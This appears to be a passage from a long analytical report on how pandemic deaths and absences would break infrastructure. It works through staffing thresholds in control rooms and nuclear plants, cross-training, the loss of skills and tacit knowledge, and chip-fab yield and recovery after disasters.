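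Absences also cluster, as the quarantines of whole shifts show. If the 31 operators form four crews of seven, with three people left over, and each crew is either all present or all absent, the chance of having at least two full crews is 82% at 60% availability and 35% at 30%. Clustering therefore makes the curve flatter.

Even with these objections, a control room fails at a staffing threshold rather than declining in proportion to its workforce. But waivers change that threshold and clustering makes it less exact, so it is unwise to name a single percentage at which grids fail.

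### Nuclear crews

Nuclear plants have an unusually explicit legal minimum for staffing. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators misread its condition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 1983 with a rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), that requires a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times. This minimum is meant to be enough to handle emergencies as well as normal operation.

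The NRC's *Issue 175* notes that 50.54(m) sets no minimum for staff without a license. Separate rules cover fire brigades and emergency response. A plant can therefore comply with 50.54(m) and still have too few people to maintain its pumps.

A nuclear reactor still needs a crew after it shuts down, though a smaller one. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. Pumps must carry that heat away even in *cold shutdown*, when the cooling water is below its boiling point. One US plant's NRC license conditions set a lower minimum number of licensed operators for cold shutdown than for operation. Under Part 53, a newer set of US federal regulations, a plant must keep its approved crew until it has closed permanently and removed the fuel from the reactor vessel.

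A nuclear plant can ask the NRC for permission to run with fewer licensed operators than the rules require, and the NRC has published *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator Staffing Requirements*. Part 53 goes further and lets the applicant for a new plant propose its own minimum crew, as the NRC explains in its guidance for reviewers. That could give plants with simpler designs a lower minimum, but they would have to settle the number before an emergency.

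During COVID-19, regulators let staff work longer hours but did not reduce the number required on each shift. US rules normally limit operators and certain other nuclear workers to 72 hours in any seven days. In March 2020 the NRC offered temporary exemptions that allowed up to 86 hours, with at least ten hours off between shifts and no more than 14 twelve-hour shifts in a row. In theory, five people working the new maximum could cover about as many hours as six working the old one.

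Ordinary waivers work on a smaller scale. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* describes a case in which a short-staffed site keeps a security officer past the normal limit and must send that officer home once a replacement brings staffing up to the required level. An exemption for a whole plant has no such end point if replacements never arrive. Because tired operators make more mistakes, longer hours can safely cover a shortage only for a while. They work much better when staff are out sick and will return than when many have died.

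### Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, Europe's largest, has lost more than half its staff since Russian forces seized it in March 2022. It had 11,500 employees before the war and 4,500 under its Russian operator by early 2024, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Ukrainian nuclear staff barred from Russia-held plant*. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns against attacks on, or from, Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant* cites a count of 5,000 from the plant's Russian operators. In February 2024 the plant stopped admitting workers employed by Energoatom, the Ukrainian state nuclear company, and said all its positions were filled, Modern Power Systems' *Energoatom staff banned from ZNPP* reports.

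In February 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported in *Update 211* (2024) that the plant was giving control room operators extra simulator training so that they could work on all six reactors. Such cross-training lets a small pool of operators cover more reactors.

All six reactors were in cold shutdown throughout the summer of 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025). Staff numbers were relatively stable, but recruiting was difficult so close to the front line. The IAEA's observers saw at least three authorized people for each reactor's main control room. Maintenance continued but was less thorough than the agency would expect in normal times.

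Energoatom says that only 22 of the 159 specialists licensed to operate the reactors before the war remain, and that this is far below a safe level. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, answered that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown". Both statements appear in the Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026).

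The two sides are probably counting different people. Staffing six control rooms with three operators each takes 18 people at a time, or 36 for two shifts a day, which 22 people could not cover. Energoatom's figure seems to include only operators with prewar Ukrainian licenses, while the IAEA's includes anyone the present management has authorized. It is unclear whether the newcomers are as good. The IAEA says it cannot fully assess the staff's qualifications and training without speaking freely with them, which security personnel sometimes prevented.

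Even if Grossi is right, his judgment applies to a plant that produces no electricity, and its staff still have considerable work to do. During a power cut that began on August 20, 2026, emergency diesel generators had to run the pumps that cool all six reactors and the pools of used fuel, Nuclear Engineering International reports. By late November the plant had relied on its generators for the 28th time since the war began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reports that this episode lasted eleven days and ended only after a local ceasefire let crews repair the power line.

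Zaporizhzhia shows that a reduced workforce can hold six reactors in cold shutdown for years with fuel deliveries, spare parts and new recruits from outside. In a lethal pandemic, all three might not arrive. Zaporizhzhia does not show how many workers a plant can lose before it must stop generating, because the war, not a lack of staff, is keeping its reactors off.

### Flights halted and flights reduced

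Air traffic control has a similar staffing problem, which played out differently in two US government shutdowns. By January 25, 2019, controllers had been working without pay for more than a month. That day, about ten of them, roughly one in a thousand nationwide, did not come to work at two regional centers in Virginia and Florida. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefly halted flights into New York's LaGuardia Airport, hundreds of miles away, and delays spread to other airports.

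The much longer shutdown of late 2025 also left controllers without pay, and absences again delayed flights. This time the FAA ordered airlines to reduce their schedules at 40 busy airports. The cuts began at 4% on November 7 and were due to reach 10% a week later, but the FAA stopped the cuts at 6% as the shutdown ended and controllers returned.

Even with the staged cuts, each facility still had a minimum staffing threshold. A month earlier, one California airport tower had no controllers for several hours, and a regional facility handled its flights with long delays. But the FAA saw that shortages were getting worse and cut flights before more facilities ran out of staff. Airlines could choose which flights to cancel and tell passengers in advance. In 2019 the shortage emerged on the morning of the disruption, when the only quick remedy was to hold planes on the ground.

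### When a step can become a slope

The FAA's approach worked because each canceled flight gave controllers one less aircraft to guide, so a smaller workforce could safely handle the smaller schedule. The agency also had some warning and the authority to order the cuts. Without these three conditions, a manager who is losing workers can do little except keep operating until staffing reaches the minimum, then stop.

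A grid control room meets them only in part. Its managers can usually see absences rising and postpone planned work. But serving fewer customers frees few operators, as New York's quiet spring suggests. Most of the people in the room are *fixed labor*, the workers a system needs however little it produces. To run with fewer operators, a grid would have to merge control rooms, which takes compatible software and people who know both networks. Merging them is sensible in a quiet year but would be very hard three weeks into an epidemic.

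A group of nuclear plants has more room to adjust, because its owner can close some reactors and move the operators to others. Suppose ten reactors each need ten operators to run and four in cold shutdown. If $W$ operators remain, the number of reactors $x$ that can run satisfies

$$10x + 4(10 - x) = W, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{W - 40}{6}$$

With all 100 operators, ten reactors run. With 88 operators eight can run, with 70 only five, and with 52 only two. Each reactor still stops abruptly, but the group's output declines gradually. It falls faster than the workforce, so losing 30% of the operators cuts electricity output by half. With 40 operators left, all ten reactors are off and every operator is busy keeping them cool. If more operators die, there are no running reactors left to shut down to free up staff, and the shutdown crews fall below their minimum.

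The example also assumes that any operator can work at any reactor, but operators train and qualify on particular ones. The Zaporizhzhia plant had to retrain staff even to move them between units on the same site.

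## Cross-training and single points of expertise

A plant can have enough workers in total and still stop because it has too few of one kind. Suppose a plant employs 30 operators, 20 mechanics and 10 electricians, and needs half of each group to run each day. Illness keeps 12 people at home, six of them electricians. The plant still has 48 people for 30 jobs, but only four of the five electricians it needs, so it stops with 80% of its workforce present.

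*Cross-training* means teaching workers to do jobs other than their own. If all 60 people could do every job, any 30 of them could run the plant.

Small groups become unreliable first, even when absences are random, because random absences average out less in a small group. At 70% availability, the plant has too few operators on about 0.6% of days, too few mechanics on 1.7% and too few electricians on 4.7%, although each group has the same proportion of spare people. The plant can fill every job on 93% of days. If all 60 workers could do every job, that would rise to more than 99.9%.

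At 60% availability, the chance of a full crew is 66% with separate groups and 95% with a shared pool. Cross-training lowers the availability needed for a 90% chance from about 68% to 57%. As with control rooms that share operators, pooling cannot make up for a general shortage. At 50% availability, the shared pool has a full crew on only 55% of days.

### Two jobs each, in a ring

Teaching everyone every job would be slow and expensive, but a company can get most of the benefit with much less training. The best-known evidence comes from car manufacturing. *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (Jordan and Graves, 1991) simulated ten plants and ten car models. Each plant could build 100 cars, and demand for each model averaged 100 but varied widely.

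When each plant built only its own model, total sales averaged 853, because some plants had spare capacity while others could not keep up. When every plant could build every model, sales rose to 954. Jordan and Graves then arranged the plants in a ring and let each build just two models, one shared with each neighbor. This raised sales to 950, achieving 96% of the gain from full flexibility.

The arrangement mattered as much as the amount of flexibility. When the plants formed five separate pairs, each plant could still build two models, but sales averaged 896. With a ring missing one link, sales averaged 929.

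The same idea, known as *chaining*, works for people, without anyone having to learn more than two jobs. If nobody is left to do job 4, someone from job 3 who also knows job 4 can take it. Someone from job 2 then moves to job 3, and a spare person from job 1 moves to job 2.

But Jordan and Graves varied demand, whereas deaths remove capacity. A hypothetical crew of 20 with ten essential jobs can show whether chaining still works. Each job needs one worker and is the main job of two. The table gives the chance that the survivors can fill all ten jobs if each worker's survival is independent of the others'.

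| Workers alive | One job each | Two jobs each, in a ring | All ten jobs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 39% | 88% | 98% |
| 50% | 6% | 37% | 59% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |

With 30% of the workers dead, the ring provides most of the benefit of full cross-training. It gives an 88% chance of filling all ten jobs, compared with 65% if the same amount of training is spent on five separate pairs of jobs. With half the workers dead, the ring is much less effective than full cross-training. With 70% dead, an average of six people remain for ten jobs, and no training plan can help much.

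A mathematical result looks more encouraging at first. Chen, Chou and Sun (2025), in *Process Flexibility*, let each plant in a very long ring fail completely and independently with probability $\varepsilon$. If total capacity before any failures equals average demand, the ring's sales are at least this fraction of a fully flexible system's:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d^2}{4\left(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)d\right)}$$

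Here $d$ is the average deviation of demand from its mean, divided by the mean. If $d$ is 0.3, the ring achieves at least 92.5% of the fully flexible system's sales when no plants fail and 96.5% when half of them do. Full flexibility loses some of its advantage when plants fail because there is less spare capacity to move around.

However, even a fully flexible system loses half its sales when half its plants fail, so the ring's guaranteed sales fall from 92.5% of average demand to about 48%. A car company can sell half as many cars, but the crew in the table must do all ten of its essential jobs. After random deaths, chaining is still an efficient way to use whoever is left, but it does not replace the dead. Jordan and Graves note that flexibility has little or no value when capacity is far from demand.

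### Why companies cannot cross-train everyone

In *Chained cross-training of workers for robust performance*, Jordan, Inman and Blumenfeld (2004) warn that cross-training takes money and time, that workers can learn only a limited amount, and that it can leave people unsure who is responsible for what. UW–Madison's *Employee 'work memory' affects rotation scheduling* describes industrial engineer David Nembhard's research on how workers learn and forget. People who rotate through half a dozen jobs have lost some of their skill at the first by the time they return to it, and they may never reach their best level at any of them.

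*Analysis of process flexibility designs under disruptions* (Mehmanchi, Bidkhori and Prokopyev, 2020) compared long and short chains of plants and products in the worst case. Long chains were less affected when a whole plant failed, but short chains were less affected when enough individual links between plants and products failed. In a crew, a failed plant corresponds to a dead worker, and a failed link to a worker who can no longer do one of two jobs. A long chain of cross-training therefore protects a crew better against deaths than against widespread forgetting or expired licenses.

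A mechanic who has learned to run a reactor still cannot legally run one without a license. Even if that requirement is waived, training takes so long that a company that starts training people after the first deaths will probably finish too late for the first wave.

Deaths among trainers slow the recovery further. Suppose a company has 100 operators, ten of whom can each train four newcomers a year. If ten operators die, including one trainer, the other nine trainers can replace them in a little over three months. If 90 die, including nine trainers, the remaining trainer needs more than 22 years, which is 81 times as long for nine times as many deaths.

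Recovery would be faster if newcomers could teach. If one in ten became a teacher immediately, replacing the 90 lost operators would take about six years. But the surviving teacher is also one of the ten remaining operators and may have no time to teach.

### When nobody left knows how

A *single point of expertise* is a necessary skill that only one or very few people have. Ordinary organizations have some, and a lethal pandemic would create many more.

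Imagine that an economy's infrastructure depends on 10,000 skills and that 20 people have each one. If a fraction $m$ of the population dies and the deaths are independent, the chance that all 20 holders of a skill die is $m^{20}$. With $n$ holders per skill, the expected number of skills lost entirely is

$$10{,}000 \times m^n$$

The table shows how much depends on the number of holders.

| Holders of each skill | Skills lost at 50% mortality | At 90% | At 99% |
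|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| 5 | 313 | 5,905 | 9,510 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1,216 | 8,179 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.3 | 3,660 |

If 10,000 skills each have 20 holders, a pandemic that kills half the population will almost certainly eliminate none of them. At 90% mortality, about an eighth of the skills disappear and another 2,702 are left with exactly one holder. Keeping the expected loss below one skill requires 14 holders per skill at 50% mortality, 88 at 90% and 917 at 99%.

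If infrastructure needs every one of 10,000 skills, and 20 people hold each skill, the chance that all the skills survive falls from 69% at 60% mortality to about 1 in 3,000 at 70%. Real infrastructure is more resilient, since it can do without some skills for years and people can relearn others. The figures of 10,000 and 20 are invented, so the steepness of the drop is more informative than the exact mortality rate at which it occurs.

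It is optimistic to assume that deaths are independent, because people with the same rare skill often work together. If the 20 holders of each skill form four teams of five, and each team either lives or dies as a whole, the expected number of skills lost at 50% mortality rises from 0.01 to 625. At 90% mortality it rises from 1,216 to 6,561. At either mortality rate, the average number of surviving experts is the same as with independent deaths, but they are concentrated in fewer skills.

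Survivors also have to reach the place that needs them. If half the population dies and only one survivor in ten can travel to the right site, about 3,585 skills are unavailable there, nearly three times the number lost at 90% mortality with unrestricted travel. Experts who survive but cannot travel may still be able to give instructions by phone if the network is working.

### The truck factor

Software projects offer evidence on what happens when the people who understand a system leave. Programmers call the number of developers who would have to quit or be hit by a truck before a project was in serious trouble its *truck factor*. A project with a truck factor of one has a single point of expertise.

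Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They worked out which developers knew each file well from who had created it and how often each developer had changed it. They then removed developers one at a time, starting with whoever knew the most files, until those remaining knew fewer than half of the files. The truck factor was the number of developers removed.

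The truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose loss would leave a project in serious trouble, was one or two in 65% of the projects. For the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, it was 57. Avelino and colleagues also asked developers about their own projects. Developers from 30 projects agreed at least partly that losing the people counted in the truck factor would cause trouble, while developers from 27 disagreed. Most of those who disagreed said that someone else could take over.

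Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) later tested that belief in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*. They examined 1,932 popular projects and found 315 that had lost all their core developers at some point. They counted developers as gone if their last contribution came at least a year before the project's most recent one. A project survived if it later attracted at least one new core developer.

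Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived. One new core developer was enough in 86% of these rescues, and about half of the rescued projects relied entirely on people who had already contributed to them. This partly supports cross-training, because a person who already knows part of a system can take over when its experts leave. In a survey of 33 rescuers, the most common motive was that they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the original code.

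Less popular projects seem to do worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 36,464 projects and found that about 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. The surviving projects had more contributors and were older than the others, but Avelino and colleagues had found survivors to be somewhat younger, so age is a poor guide to which projects will recover.

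Dependence on one person is even more common across all public code. According to *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026), a single developer made at least half of the recorded changes in 96% of 189.9 million projects. Many are presumably hobby projects that nobody else needs.

The survival rates do not transfer directly to power plants. Most of the departing developers were still alive and could answer an email, and their successors had the complete code and could safely experiment on a copy. A turbine mechanic's successor would have neither advantage. A utility can pay people to learn a job, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers, but a recovery rate of 27–41% still looks optimistic for physical skills after mass deaths, because few people would be left to hire.

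### What the laser builders did not write down

In a 2015 survey by Avelino and colleagues, developers recommended documentation far more often than any other protection against losing key people. But *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people learn by practice and do not fully write down, is hard to document. For example, a cyclist can ride well without being able to explain how to balance.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how this kind of knowledge spread among physicists building TEA lasers, which are gas lasers that work at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the design in 1970. Collins interviewed staff at the seven British laboratories he could find that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America.

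Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Even a visit was often not enough, because the hosts did not fully understand why their own lasers worked.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a detail that the articles left out. Builders who followed a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the laser's top electrode too long. The wire's inductance (its resistance to changes in current) kept the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

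Instructions could also make the work look harder than it was. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and could not make them. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail instead, and its laser worked.

Collins did not conclude that building the laser from published sources was impossible. Some of the information was missing because competing scientists withheld it, not because it was tacit. One later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it first phoned its authors to check the measurements. The case shows that ordinary technical writing can leave out something essential without the writer or the reader noticing. It is weaker evidence about what people could do with a manual written for complete strangers.

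### Manuals, recordings and AI guidance

Companies can now record far more than the laser builders wrote down. A video of a working laboratory would probably have shown the metal frame, even if nobody had thought to mention it. Sensor logs, maintenance records and recordings of difficult repairs could preserve similar details in a power plant. These records are least likely to cover rare faults, because a repair that a plant needs once in 20 years may never have been filmed.

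AI could make such records easier to use. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a case in which every chip industry worker disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks restarting production could take the rest of humanity decades. Cotra replies that companies might already have trained AI on the workers' know-how, because automating their jobs is profitable. AI might also become good enough at reading and experimenting to rediscover what was missing.

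Cotra and Lee both think that AI could guide unskilled people through cameras and earpieces well before robots could do everything those people do. They disagree about how many people would be needed. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough in a highly automated economy, while Lee expects that it would take tens of millions, because somebody has to be physically present at each mine, telephone pole and crawl space. Good advice would let a survivor do an unfamiliar job, but the survivor could still work in only one place at a time.

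These are forecasts, and helping a novice with a routine repair is much easier than replacing a plant's last expert. Guidance should work best where experts are still available to correct it, so a company would get more from an assistant it tested before a pandemic than from one it switched on after one began. The company would also need a copy that runs on site, since a remote assistant is useless when power or communications fail.

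Relying on AI in normal times could also leave fewer people with expertise. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) estimates how AI use would change the truck factors of 24 software projects under five scenarios. Of the 120 estimates, 86 were lower than the original truck factors, by a median of two developers. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the direction is plausible because people who let AI write their code have less reason to learn how it works. Technicians who always follow an AI assistant's instructions might also have less reason to learn how their equipment works.

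The earlier skill arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a good archive or AI assistant could help. With 20 holders per skill and independent deaths, the expected loss reaches one skill at about 63% mortality. That threshold would rise to about 71% if survivors could rebuild nine out of ten lost skills from records and AI guidance, and to about 79% if they could rebuild 99 out of 100. At 90% mortality, survivors who could rebuild nine in ten would still be missing about 122 skills, and they would have to learn the other 1,094 before the systems that depended on those skills broke down.

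## Chip fabrication: many exacting steps in a row

A control room fails when too few people come in, but a fab can also fail with plenty of people at work if they do their jobs slightly less well than the people they replaced.

A chip begins as part of a bare silicon wafer. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted material and polish the surface. They repeat this cycle, with variations, for hundreds of steps. Each layer has to line up with the ones beneath it. A speck of dust or a slightly misaligned pattern can break a connection. Once later layers cover the break, nobody can repair it, and all the work done on that chip after the break is wasted.

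### Five hundred steps

Suppose a process has $n$ steps, and each leaves a chip undamaged with probability $p$, whatever happens at the other steps. The share of good chips, which the industry calls the *yield*, is

$$Y = p^n$$

With 500 steps, a 99.9% success rate at each step gives a yield of about 61%, while a 99% rate gives less than 1%. A single fatal error ruins a chip, and the lower rate raises the average number of these errors per chip from 0.5 to 5, so almost every chip has at least one.

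| Success at each step | Yield after 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |

Output can collapse while most of the steps still work. A wafer returns to the same types of machine many times, so one badly adjusted type can spoil many steps. Suppose 50 of the 500 steps use that type, and the success rate of each drops from 99.99% to 95%. The other 450 steps work as well as before, but the yield falls from 95% to about 7%.

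A slower decline could be hard to recognize in time. Suppose a short-staffed fab stopped correcting small drifts in its machines, and the error rate at every step doubled each week from 0.01%. The error rate reached after two weeks would give a yield of 82%, which a company could live with. The rate after four weeks would give 45%, and the rate after six weeks 4%, although each step would still succeed more than 99% of the time. The decline would be smooth, but a customer waiting for chips would experience it as a failure threshold.

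Real fabs have some protection against errors and defects. If workers notice a misprinted pattern before etching, they can wash it off and print it again. Chip designers include spare circuits, and companies can sell a processor with one faulty core as a cheaper model.

None of this helps if a step stops altogether, because wafers cannot go on to the next one. Toshiba (2025), reviewing how its chip plants recovered from earthquakes, warns that losing even one piece of equipment can significantly affect a whole production line.

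### The O-ring theory

Economists have a general model of such processes. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components, exploded because cold weather made one of them, a seal called an O-ring, malfunction. Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to introduce a formula for production in which a mistake at any task can destroy most of the product's value:

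$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

Here $E(y)$ is expected output, $k$ is capital such as machinery, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly output responds to capital. There are $n$ tasks, and $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital if every task goes perfectly. The symbol $\prod$ means that all the $q_i$ are multiplied together. Each $q_i$ is the share of the product's maximum value that survives task $i$, on average. A $q$ of 0.95 might mean that one attempt in 20 ruins the product, or that every attempt lowers its value by 5%. If every task has the same $q$, multiplying them together gives $q^n$, which is the yield formula again.

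In Kremer's example, the effects of work quality in different tasks multiply, so if quality halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, even though everyone else works as well as before.

The model assumes that every task must succeed for the product to have its full value, and that workers' mistakes are independent. It also assumes that a firm cannot make up for poor work by adding workers, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef in Kremer's example. In the basic version of the model, technology fixes the number of tasks.

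A fab fits that last assumption well. A utility might replace one experienced line worker with two slower trainees, but doubling the number of novices around a fab's machine will not bring it back within tolerance. The assumption that mistakes are independent is more doubtful, because a contaminated batch of chemicals or a poorly trained shift can damage the same wafers several times. Other wafers then come out better than the formula predicts, because some of the mistakes fall on chips that were already ruined.

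Kremer's theory is about workers' skill, so it needs some adapting to cover absence. If a worker dies and a less skilled one takes over, $q$ falls for that task, and if nobody takes over, $q$ and output are both zero.

### The people in an automated building

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, employs a lot of people for such an automated business. It has more than 90,000 employees, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. TSMC reports that its plants had the capacity to process over 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025. That is about 190 wafers a year per employee, including researchers and office staff.

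Machines now do most of the carrying. At Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, about 700 vehicles move wafers along 13 miles of rail, much of it on the ceiling, according to a press report quoted by UC Davis. In the longer term, the industry wants to build "lights-out" fabs, which would run with as little human intervention as possible. Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains In Chip Industry* lists the goals of such a fab as maximum machine uptime, no unscheduled maintenance stops, and software that directs each batch of wafers in real time.

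Maintenance still needs people. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, describes automating preventive maintenance as a foundational step toward autonomous fabs, so fabs have yet to complete it. SEMI says the remaining obstacle is getting equipment, robots and data systems to work together, rather than the technology itself. SEMI writes technical standards, so it would naturally emphasize the part of the problem that standards can solve.

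Fab robots are best at specific, repetitive tasks, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, though one supplier has deployed a collaborative maintenance robot. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* reports that the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics plans to use more than 100 humanoid robots in its older fabs. They will do routine and physically demanding jobs, so they should relieve operators more than engineers.

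The engineers' work is harder to make routine. Equipment engineers keep the machines running, and process engineers decide what the machines should do to the wafer. *Semiconductor Fabs III* describes how they trace a fault. If tests show that transistors switch on at the wrong voltage, the likely cause is the step that grows a thin insulating layer, and only one or two machines might do that step. The engineers responsible for it then search the machines' signals and maintenance history. To change the process, they must get permission to run experimental wafers and review the results before applying the change to every wafer.

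Some of the people a fab needs work for other companies. Industry insiders cited in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* said that lithography machines, which print the patterns, take longer than other equipment to recalibrate after an earthquake because the supplier has to help. Fabs also depend on a constant supply of gases, chemicals and ultrapure water, which workers must produce, deliver and test. *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) describes a shortage of hydrogen peroxide for chipmaking after Japan's 2011 earthquake damaged petrochemical plants.

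Experienced people also have to travel to new fabs. Financial News (2026) reported in April that Samsung was sending a second wave of engineers from Korea to its new plant in Taylor, Texas, to check yields and handle mass production and quality control. Even with new machines, the company evidently does not expect to reach a good yield without experienced engineers.

No public count shows how many people each part of chipmaking needs. In a discussion with Lee about AI's dependence on humans, Cotra proposes a research project to map which tasks at TSMC people do and which machines do.

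### A week without power, six weeks without normal output

Accidents and disasters show how hard it is to restart a fab. During a severe freeze in February 2021, Austin's electric utility cut power to the city's chip plants to supply homes.

NXP, a chipmaker with two fabs there, says a planned shutdown normally takes about a week and the restart another two, but this time it had only hours to shut down. About 20 people stayed at each site around the clock, many sleeping on cots, to keep the tanks of chemicals and gases safe. They were fixed labor, like the operators who cool a reactor after it shuts down.

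Pipes in the air-handling equipment burst in the cold, and workers had to cut a hole in the roof and lower replacement parts through it by crane. Staff then had to power up, inspect and test just under 1,000 machines in each fab. NXP resumed initial operations on March 11, more than three weeks after the shutdown, according to Asia Economy's *NXP Resumes Operations at Austin Plant After One Month Halt*.

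A company executive says in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* that Samsung's Austin plant also had some warning and time to prepare. Woo reports in *Samsung Electronics' US Austin Plant Resumes Normal Operations After 6-Week Shutdown* that Samsung immediately sent about 300 of its own and its partners' employees to restore production. Power returned the following week, but by March 31, about six weeks after the shutdown, the plant had reached only 90% of normal production, according to The Korea Times (2021). The stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost Samsung 300–400 billion won, or roughly $270–360 million.

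This is hysteresis with a fairly mild cause. The fab could not simply resume where it had stopped, even though the power had come back and the staff had never left.

### Naka and the outside helpers

The earthquake of March 2011 did far more damage to a Renesas chip plant in Naka, Japan. It brought down walls and ceilings and partly or completely wrecked hundreds of precision machines. At the time, the plant made about 20% of the world's automotive microcontrollers, the small processors that control engines, brakes and other parts of a car.

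Ten days after the earthquake, Renesas expected to need until September to restart mass production. Carmakers, electronics companies, equipment makers and builders then sent helpers, more than 2,500 a day at the peak, and work continued day and night. Renesas restarted mass production in June (Renesas, 2011). Matsuo credits this effort with halving the time, though the first estimate may have been cautious.

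New chips did not appear immediately, because a wafer took about two months to pass through the plant. Renesas also moved some production to other factories. This was difficult because its fabs had once belonged to different companies and had developed different know-how, so a product could not easily move between them even if the wafers and circuit sizes matched. One outside manufacturer got work partly because it had taken over an old fab that some Renesas engineers knew. With these extra sources, Renesas expected its supply to return to normal by the end of September, more than six months after the earthquake.

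### Three days in Taiwan

Fabs can recover much faster if the damage is slight. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan on April 3, 2024, more than 70% of TSMC's chipmaking equipment was working again within ten hours, and all of it by the end of the third day, according to the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The fabs had kept their power, and their most important machines were undamaged. TSMC credited the recovery to regular drills and long experience, and its chief executive thanked employees and suppliers for their hard work.

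Even so, the company had to scrap some of the wafers in progress. TSMC (2025) reported that it scrapped more after a magnitude 6.4 earthquake on January 21, 2025, which also caused no structural damage. TSMC says its losses after insurance were about NT$3 billion for the 2024 earthquake and NT$5.3 billion for the 2025 one. A short interruption can be expensive even when the building is undamaged, because a fab can have two months of unfinished work on the line.

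### Too few people to mend the ducts

NXP, Samsung, Renesas and TSMC made these recoveries with nearly all their own experts, and they could call on healthy staff from suppliers or other companies. The cases therefore show how long it takes to repair a fab with plenty of help. A pandemic would break fewer machines, but it would also take away the people who repair them.

Toshiba's recovery from an earthquake on New Year's Day 2024 gives a small indication of what a labor shortage does. Its plant in Nomi, Japan, kept its power and water, but many exhaust ducts cracked, and workers to repair them were hard to find during the long holiday. Cramped spaces and missing scaffolding caused further delay. Toshiba could not begin restoring the equipment for 21 days, and it took 35 days to return to normal production. The shortage lasted only through the holiday, and engineers from contractors and other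 Toshiba plants still arrived quickly.

If many fabs stopped together, they would also compete for the same specialists. Suppose 20 fabs have stopped, each needs a visiting team for three months, and the toolmakers have two teams. The last fab would restart after 30 months. If deaths left the toolmakers with only one team, it would restart after 60 months, even though the fabs were no more damaged.

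### An industry without its people

Timothy B. Lee imagines the extreme case, in which the chip industry's workers vanish but its machines and textbooks remain. He guesses that a restart could take decades because the work depends on tacit knowledge. He says thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

Ajeya Cotra first replies that companies might already have trained AI on this know-how for profit. Lee wonders how large the profit would be, since he assumes that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and would not run much faster without people. Cotra answers that the main profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want chips faster than TSMC is expanding and a lack of trained people makes it harder to build plants elsewhere.

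TSMC's own records offer her some support. TSMC reports that its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal system between 2013 and 2025, so a good deal of fab know-how evidently can be written down. But the number doesn't show how much remains unwritten, and a collection of separate secrets is not a guide to running a fab.

Cotra's second reply, that a capable AI could rediscover what was missing, seems plausible, but the time needed depends partly on how long wafers take to go through the fab. Suppose each batch takes two months, and the newcomers begin with a 10% error rate at each of 500 steps and halve it with every batch. After six months, fewer than one chip in 500 works. After 14 months, about two-thirds do. If halving the error rate takes ten successive batches instead, reaching the same yield takes almost 12 years.

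Good experimenters could shorten this by testing small parts of the process separately. They would also need replacement parts and pure materials throughout, many of which were made by people from the vanished industry. Lee's guess of decades is not absurd, but it depends heavily on how fast the newcomers learn and what else still works. The Renesas case gives only a lower bound, because the company needed months to restore supply even with its own experts and thousands of helpers.

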